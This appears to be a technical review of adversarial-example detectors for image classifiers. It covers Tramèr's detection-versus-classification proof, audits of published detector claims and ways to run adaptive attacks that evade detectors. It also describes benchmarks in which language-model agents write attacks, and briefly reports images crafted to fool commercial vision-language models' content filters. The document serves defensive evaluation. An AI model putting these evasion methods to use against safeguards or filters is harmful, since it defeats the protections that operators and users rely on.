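Tramèr's proof concerns a classifier and detector combined into one system. The system is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it accepts $x$ and classifies it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly classifies every altered image within $\epsilon$ of $x$.

Anyone with such a system can build a classifier that never rejects an input. Given a possibly altered image $\hat{x}$, it works as follows:

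1. Run the system on $\hat{x}$. If the system accepts the image, return its label.
2. If the system rejects $\hat{x}$, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of it for one that the system accepts. Call this image $x'$ and return its label.
3. If no such image exists, return a random label.

If the attacker has changed $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$, the search must succeed, because the system accepts the original image $x$, which is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$.

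The search might find a different image first, but its label will still be right. Writing $d$ for the distance between two images, the triangle inequality gives

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon.$$

So $x'$ is within $\epsilon$ of the original. The system either rejects or correctly classifies any image within that distance. It accepted $x'$, so the label it assigned must be correct.

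Suppose a single pixel has an original value of 100 and $\epsilon$ is 8. The attacker may move the pixel by 4, say to 104. The search then covers values from 100 to 108, which include the original and are all within 8 of it.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one. In both cases, errors can be corrected only up to about half the distance at which they can be detected.

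Someone could write down the classifier in the proof but probably couldn't run it, because its search may have to cover more than $10^{2900}$ versions of a CIFAR-10 image if $\epsilon/2$ is 4 brightness levels. The system might accept only a handful of these versions. A gradient search, which some purifiers use, could look for one, but with a deep network it may fail even when an acceptable image exists.

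Tramèr also proved the reverse. A classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ becomes a detector that is robust at distance $\epsilon$ if it rejects every image that has a neighbour within $\epsilon/2$ with a different predicted class. The detector also rejects clean images near a class boundary, so its accuracy on clean images may be only as high as the original classifier's robust accuracy. Apart from computing time, robust detection at one distance is therefore as hard as robust classification at half that distance.

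### Why an impractical classifier still matters

Tramèr's construction turns a robust detector into a robust classifier that would take too much computation to run. He argues that the result still matters because robust classifiers seem to be limited more by training data than by computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but does much worse on new ones. The construction needs no extra training data, because all the extra computation happens when the classifier receives an image. A highly robust detector would therefore imply a large advance in classification with the same data.

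Tramèr acknowledges that this argument has a weak point, because nobody knows whether an enormous search at the time of use could make classifiers much more robust. If it could, very strong detectors might exist even though practical classifiers remain weak. People recognise slightly altered pictures without difficulty, so robust classification must be possible. The proof doesn't rule out good detectors, but it is a reason to examine large claims about them closely.

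Certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, closely fit the predicted factor of two. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% at a budget of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice these budgets, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%. Certified detectors show that guaranteed detection is possible, though so far at low accuracy.

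The proof needs a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. The size of the altered area, the usual measure of a patch attack, doesn't obey it, so the result doesn't cover patches.

### Twelve doubtful claims out of fourteen

Tramèr used the proof to check fourteen published detectors. For each, he estimated the robust accuracy that its inventors had implicitly claimed, and compared it with the best robust classifier he knew of at half the budget. When a paper gave only error rates, he used

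$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 1 - (\text{false positive rate} + \text{share of attacks missed} + \text{classifier's error rate}).$$

This estimate is cautious because it can count the same image more than once. Even so, twelve of the fourteen detectors would have implied a classifier more robust than the best one available.

A CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues (2021) shows how the check works. The classifier was wrong on 5% of clean images, while the detector rejected 20% of clean images and missed up to 19% of attacks at a Euclidean budget of 4. These figures imply a robust accuracy of at least 56%, but the best classifier scored 10% at half the budget.

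The same team's MNIST result was even less plausible. Its budget of 8.9 was larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could usually submit that other image, which a detector should accept because it is an ordinary image of a digit.

Tramèr's list also includes a 2020 CIFAR-10 claim from Yin and colleagues, probably about their method with one detector per class. The claim implies a robust accuracy of at least 90% at a Euclidean budget of 1.7, while the best classifier scored 66% at half that budget. This check still applies to detectors trained against an inner attack.

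Most of the fourteen papers tested only fixed attacks, which Tramèr gives as the main reason for their high claims. Some, including the paper by Raghuram and colleagues, used adaptive attacks that were probably too weak. A claim that passes the check could still be false, because a detector that never seemed better than the best classifiers may still be much worse than its inventors believe.

### Detectors from 2024 to 2026

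Three recent detectors differ widely in how their developers tested them. All the figures below are the developers' own, and the two detectors from 2026 are too new to have had much outside testing.

| Detector | Did it train against attacks on itself? | Attacks in the test | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamically Stable System (2024) | No | Six attacks on the classifier alone | 0.978 on CIFAR-10 |
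| Signature-guided verifier (2026) | Yes | Four attacks on the classifier and detector | 0.79 on CIFAR-10 under the maximum norm |
| GraphRectify (2026) | No | Four attacks on the classifier and detector | 0.877 across three datasets |

The detector with the highest score faced the easiest test.

*Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System* (Long, Lin and Yang, 2024) describes a detector that repeatedly damages and repairs an image. In each round, it uses the classifier's gradient to choose 3% of the pixels, erases them, and has another network fill them in. It then measures how far the image and the classifier's scores have moved. Clean images should stay close to their starting point, while adversarial ones should drift away. A simple statistical model then classifies the image as clean or adversarial.

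The average AUC was 0.998 on MNIST, 0.978 on CIFAR-10 and 0.945 on CIFAR-100. For each attack, the decision model was trained on 80% of the examples and tested on the rest. When it was trained only on FGSM and tested on five other attacks, the average on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.886. An older method, which checks whether predictions change when the image is blurred or reduced to fewer brightness levels, scored 0.911.

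Long and colleagues support their design with Lyapunov's stability theory, which concerns whether a disturbed system stays near its starting point. Their argument assumes that the repair step treats an adversarial image according to its original class. An adaptive attacker would try to make that assumption false. They could calculate gradients through the repair network, using a smooth approximation of the abrupt choice of pixels, and search for a misclassified image that doesn't drift. Long and colleagues report no attack of this kind, so their results give little evidence about whether one would work.

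Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) give a more realistic picture of what training against attacks can achieve in *Learning to Verify*. They keep the classifier fixed and train a copy of it, the verifier, to recover the true class of attacked images. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives too low a probability to the classifier's chosen class. Each class has its own threshold, and the system rejects about 5% of clean images.

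The inner attack takes seven PGD steps to push the classifier towards a chosen wrong class, push the verifier away from the true class, and make the classifier's internal activations resemble those of real images from the wrong class. To measure this resemblance, the researchers use a "signature" for each class, made from up to 256 activations that best separate its genuine members from impostors.

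The final test used attacks that targeted both networks, including ordinary PGD, Auto-PGD and AutoAttack images refined to fool the verifier. The verifier had trained only on PGD, but results were very similar for all three. With a budget of 8/255, it accepted about 57% of successful attacks on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), and about 51% on STL-10 (larger photographs). Four simpler detectors accepted at least 97% when attacks targeted them directly.

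Tramèr's formula gives this system a robust accuracy of about 30% on CIFAR-10, after subtracting 57% for missed attacks, 6% for rejected clean images and 7% for the classifier's own errors. He put the best classifier's robust accuracy at about 79% for half the budget, so the claim is plausible. It may still overstate the system's robustness, because each attack had to produce one particular wrong class, which is harder than producing any wrong class.

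Nearly all of the benefit came from training against attacks. Without it, the AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.817 to 0.010 in a separate comparison, and the verifier accepted 99.8% of attacks. The signatures improved accuracy on clean images but made detection slightly worse. Against PGD, the verifier had an AUC of 0.79 when trained with them and 0.83 when trained without them.

The verifier did much worse against a Carlini-Wagner attack with a Euclidean budget of 3.0, accepting 96% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN. The large budget may be part of the reason, since changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean change of only about 1.7. On STL-10 the verifier accepted 38%. STL-10 images are originally 96 × 96 pixels, so if the researchers kept that size, the attacker had to spread the same budget over nine times as many values as in a CIFAR-10 image.

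The detector in *GraphRectify*, by the same two researchers, summarises features from four of the classifier's layers and examines how they relate to one another. When the classifier changes, small added networks adjust the new features to resemble those the detector was trained on. The old classifier must keep running to guide this adjustment, which adds computation to every decision.

This detector was trained only on PGD attacks against the classifier. Its AUC averaged 0.877 against the four joint attacks in the final test, with a budget of 8/255, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch for the new classifier. However, its accuracy with a fixed threshold was only 71%.

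The scores for individual attacks suggest that the test was too easy. The AUC was 0.836 against one-step FGSM but 0.912 against the 100-step attack, which should have been better at finding images that fool both networks. The objective may explain this. It adds the classifier's loss and subtracts the detector's with equal weight. The detector's loss can't fall below zero, but the classifier's can keep rising, so a long attack may make the misclassification more confident while making the image easier to detect. Trying other weights, or keeping the least detectable misclassified image from all four attacks, would probably lower the detector's score.

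## How should claims of robustness to adaptive attacks be tested?

A tester should attack the complete system with a loss chosen for the defence, keep searching until the result stops improving, and confirm that the attack always works when the budget is large enough. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues retested thirteen published defences in this way and circumvented all of them, although most of the inventors had already run adaptive attacks. Standard attack suites and automated tools can find some of the same weaknesses, but a defence that survives them may still fail against an attack written for it.

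### Thirteen defences retested

Tramèr and colleagues chose defences from papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. Each defence had to illustrate a distinct idea, so they kept only one when two seemed likely to fail in the same way. They published results for every defence they initially chose, including any that held up.

The share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But many developers reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Others ran their attacks for too few steps, or used a loss that gradient descent could not optimise. The attacks that succeeded needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the developers' own.

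| Defence | Test | Inventors' claim | Result of the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% accuracy |
| The Odds are Odd (a detector) | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |
| Error-correcting codes | CIFAR-10, budget 0.031 | 57% accuracy | Under 5% accuracy |
| Sparse Fourier transform | MNIST, number of pixels changed | Over 75% accuracy with 55 pixels changed | Median of about 15 pixels changed per successful attack |

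Twelve of the thirteen teams accepted that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues allow that some versions of the ideas behind these defences might improve robustness, but only a strong adaptive test could show it.

The thirteen defences included Yin and colleagues' method of training one detector per class. Tramèr and colleagues list three lessons from this case: change the attack's objective, make sure the loss tracks the attack's success, and use a strong adaptive attack during training.

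*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that strong adaptive attacks also defeated all twelve of the language-model defences tested, including filters.

### A detector that measures the effect of noise

The Odds are Odd, a detector from 2019, relies on the idea that random noise disturbs the classifier's answer more on adversarial images than on clean ones. Let $z_y(x)$ be the classifier's raw score for the class it predicts and $z_i(x)$ its score for another class. The detector adds noise $\delta$ many times and measures how much the predicted class's lead falls on average:

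$$\text{drop}_i = \big[z_y(x) - z_i(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[z_y(x+\delta) - z_i(x+\delta)\big].$$

It rejects the image if the drop is too large for any other class. The made-up numbers below, with a threshold of 3, show why this catches ordinary attacks.

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 7 | 1 | Accepted |
| From PGD | 30 | 20 | 10 | Rejected |
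| From the Carlini-Wagner attack | 0.1 | −6 | 6.1 | Rejected |
| Altered to match a clean image's scores | 8 | 6.5 | 1.5 | Accepted |

PGD keeps increasing the wrong class's lead over the other classes, so the lead becomes abnormally large and can drop further. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops at the class boundary, where a little noise is enough to restore the original class.

The detector's inventors tried an adaptive attack that combined PGD with averaging over the noise. This made the misclassification more stable, but the attack was still designed to maximise the wrong class's lead over the others, so the detector caught most of the adversarial images.

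Tramèr and colleagues looked instead for an adversarial image with ordinary scores. They took a clean image $x_t$ from another class and altered the input until the classifier's raw scores were as close as possible to those of $x_t$:

$$\min_{x'} \|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

This attack fooled the classifier every time. The detector caught 17% of the images when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten sources. When the researchers also averaged this loss over the noise, the detector caught none. Averaging was a sensible idea in the original test, but the inventors applied it to the wrong loss.

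A similar attack defeated a generative classifier that rejects inputs with unusual class probabilities. On CIFAR-10, this classifier takes the features of an ordinary network as input. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its features resembled those of a clean image from another class, and every attack fooled the classifier and evaded its detector. Feature matching is a good first attack on detectors that use such features, because any statistic they compute from the matched features will also look normal.

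Matching is harder when the classifier is adversarially trained. Tramèr and colleagues left open how well the defence from *The Odds are Odd* would work with such a classifier.

### A classifier whose gradients mislead

k-Winners-Take-All changes the classifier itself. In each layer it keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. If a layer computes (5.0, 4.9, 1.0) and keeps one value, the output is (5.0, 0, 0). A small change to the input might turn the values into (4.9, 5.0, 1.0), and the output then jumps to (0, 5.0, 0). The gradient describes what happens between such jumps, but not the jumps themselves.

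The defence's inventors made the gradients useless on purpose. They tested it with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with what they considered the strongest black-box attack, images that fooled a separately trained copy. They did not try attacks that learn from the real model's scores or labels.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down without steadily improving, so running the same attack for longer would probably not have helped much. They then estimated the average slope of the loss around each image from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies. Averaging helps because small bumps in the loss can make the slope at a single point misleading, even when the loss has a clear trend over a wider area.

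After 100 steps of this attack, the ordinary version's accuracy was 0%, compared with the 13.1% its inventors had claimed, and the adversarially trained version's was 0.16%, compared with a claimed 50.0%. The attack took a lot of computation, about two million evaluations per image, but it showed that the defence had only made adversarial examples harder to find.

### Checks for an adaptive test

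An attack should target every part of the system that affects the output. The sparse Fourier defence compresses and reconstructs each image before classification. In its original evaluation, adversarial images were made for the classifier alone, then passed through this step to see whether it removed the changes. Tramèr and colleagues rewrote the step in software that calculates gradients automatically and ran an existing attack through the whole system. This attack needed to change no more pixels than an attack on an undefended model.

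The attack should also use a loss for which a higher value always means a stronger attack. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss consistent, and they found that many tests used losses without this property. Suppose $m$ is the lead of a wrong class over the true one, and $d$ is a detector's score, which is positive when it rejects the image. One altered image has $m = 9$ and $d = 3$, and another has $m = 2$ and $d = -1$. Only the second gets past both the classifier and the detector, but the loss $m - d$ is higher for the first, at 6 against 3, so even a perfect search for the highest loss could return a failed attack. The loss $\min(m, -d)$ gives −3 for the first and 1 for the second, and is above zero only when the attack has succeeded.

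Attacks need enough steps and several starting points. The original evaluation of a defence that combines several deliberately diverse classifiers used only ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget, so a pixel starting from its original value could reach the edge of the budget only if all ten steps went in the same direction. BIM also tended to do better than PGD, its random-start version, which led Tramèr and colleagues to suspect that neither had run for long enough. They say that repeated random starts can raise an attack's success rate by 10% or more.

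Small improvements to an attack can add up, as they did against the error-correcting defence, which trains many classifiers on different yes-or-no questions and picks the class whose pattern of answers fits best. Correcting the attack's loss function cut the defence's accuracy to below 20%. Targeting each wrong class in turn, restarting five times, and keeping any successful image found along the way then cut it to below 5%.

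Giving an attack a very large budget tests whether the attack itself works. With a budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can turn every picture the same plain grey, so a classifier with ten equally common classes can be right only 10% of the time. The original evaluation of the error-correcting defence reported nearly 40% accuracy at this budget, so its attack was missing changes that would certainly have worked. It missed them because a series of exponentials and logarithms made the gradients numerically unstable.

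The equivalent test for a detector is to let the attacker submit an ordinary image of another class. The detector should accept it about as often as it accepts any clean image. If the detector has a 5% false positive rate, a good attack with an unlimited budget should therefore get past the whole system at least 95% of the time, apart from the classifier's own mistakes on such images.

Testers should also try attacks that don't need gradients. If one of these beats PGD within the same budget, PGD's gradients are misleading or its search is too short. Random noise can also be informative. On MNIST, trying thousands of random changes per image cut the generative classifier's accuracy below 50%, because the classifier's answers varied even when the image didn't. It misclassified the same clean image 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit that image without adding any noise until the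 classifier got it wrong.

Attacks developed on a substitute model are a weaker check. Tramèr and colleagues say that even the best usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claim of less than about 50% accuracy under attack. These attacks can do much better when the models share similar features. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used ordinary PGD on public image encoders and tested the resulting images on six commercial models that answer questions about pictures. Attacks on identity recognition and content filters succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time. A successful substitute attack is good evidence of a weakness, though failure is little evidence of robustness.

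### Why a detector needs a low false positive rate

If one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks while wrongly rejecting 5% of clean inputs, only about 0.2% of the inputs it rejects are attacks. A reviewer would have to check more than 500 rejected inputs for each real attack.

For half of the rejections to be attacks, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%. Many of the tests described earlier set it at 5%, which is useful for comparing detectors but far too high for this service. CIFAR-10's test set is also too small to measure such a low rate reliably. It has 10,000 images, so a rate of 0.01% means one wrong rejection. Even if a detector rejected none of them, its true rate could be as high as 0.03%, at 95% confidence.

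AUC can't replace the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. Suppose one detector scores 90% of attacks above every clean image and the other 10% below every clean image. A second detector scores all attacks above 90% of clean images but below the remaining 10%. Both have an AUC of 0.9. At a false positive rate of 1%, the first catches 90% of attacks and the second catches none.

Evaluations should report the share of successful attacks that the detector catches at one or more low false positive rates, with thresholds set on separate clean images. The acceptable false positive rate depends on the application. A system that passes rejected inputs to another model can tolerate more false positives than one that stops a car when it rejects an input.

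### What AutoAttack can show about a detector

AutoAttack works well as a standard test for ordinary classifiers because everyone runs the same four attacks with the same settings. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients.

The suite is normally designed to cause misclassification, not to evade a separate detector. It also stops attacking an image once one attack fools the classifier, so the detector may reject the result even though a later attack would have produced an image that it accepted. A detector that misses these images has failed an easy test, but an adaptive attack might still succeed against one that catches them.

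Joining the classifier and detector into one network with an extra "adversarial" class doesn't solve the problem by itself. An untargeted attack counts any wrong class as a success, so it could succeed by making the detector reject the image. The tester has to target the ordinary wrong classes or write a different loss. The test is then no longer standard AutoAttack, and its result depends on how well the tester adapted it.

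*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) reports a standardised test of this easier kind, using attacks such as PGD that target the classifier and ignore the detector. The test covered 16 out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors that work with an already trained classifier. An OOD detector looks for inputs unlike the classifier's training data, such as a photograph of an object that belongs to none of its classes. It scores each input and rejects those below a threshold.

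Only two of the 16 out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors were rated as even partly robust. Both use Mahalanobis distance, a detection method that Karkar and colleagues had already evaded on about a quarter of images with a decision-based attack. Many OOD detectors were designed to find unfamiliar objects, so they struggle with adversarial images, which still show objects from the training classes. The other 14 detectors failed even this test, which is strong evidence that they would not protect against attackers.

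Lorenz and colleagues want every new OOD detector to be tested against fixed attacks on a shared dataset. They place adaptive attacks at the last level of their roadmap, but don't regard resistance to them as the ultimate goal for OOD detectors. That is reasonable for a detector meant only to flag unfamiliar photographs, but if its inventors say that it also stops attackers, they need to test it against attackers who know about it.

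### Can software build the adaptive attack?

Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes A³, a tool that partly automates the work by searching for the combination of components from existing attacks that works best against a given defence. A³ partly rediscovered some handmade attacks not in its search space, and improved on others.

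The tool can only combine components it has been given, so experts still have to invent new kinds of attack. Its search also doesn't account for how long each attack runs, so it can spend a lot of time on slow attacks even when a fast one exists.

Language-model agents can write new attack code instead of choosing from fixed components. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built the *AutoAdvExBench* benchmark to measure how well these agents break defences. The researchers started with 612,495 papers, narrowed them down to 211 distinct defences with public code, and tried to run each one. Most still would not run after a few hours of work. The final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers, including some detectors and purifiers. Another 24 implementations, with much simpler code, come from a course on testing defences.

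An agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and has to return altered images. The attack counts as successful if it cuts accuracy to less than half of its original level. The researchers guided the agent through four steps:

1. Write a function that runs the defence on an image and returns class probabilities.
2. Make that function differentiable.
3. Check that the gradient is useful by running FGSM.
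4. Extend FGSM into an iterative attack.

General-purpose coding agents without this guidance broke none of the defences. The first scores date from March 2025. The conference version, *AutoAdvExBench* by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), added results for Claude Opus 4 and a group of agents in July.

| Attacker | Course defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
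| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest group of agents | 87% | 37% |

(The March version is inconsistent about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, giving both 6 and 9 of the 51 research defences. Neither is exactly 13%.)

No 2026 scores seem to have been published. *Auto-ART* (April 2026), a survey and testing tool, still describes success on course-style tasks as four to six times higher than on real ones, although the gap for the strongest group had fallen to about 2.4 times by July 2025. Newer models would probably break more than 37% of the research defences, but these results don't show how many more.

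A failed attack by an agent is poor evidence that a defence is robust. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 of the 51 research defences, and in 20 of those cases it never got past the first step, so it calculated no gradients. In another nine it could not make the defence differentiable. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, mainly because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Those failures come from awkward code, which would not stop a patient human expert.

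Researchers had already published attacks on some of these defences, so the agent might have succeeded by recalling a solution from its training. Carlini and colleagues think this had little effect, because the agent's success hardly improved even when they gave it the earlier attack paper. They also warn that some implementations of the defences may be simplified or poorly tuned, so breaking one doesn't prove that the original defence fails.

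Even so, agents are cheap enough to be worth trying before publication. The March tests cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Inventors who ran an agent on their own code could find an obvious weakness, and they could fix the problems that block the first two steps by supplying a working differentiable version.
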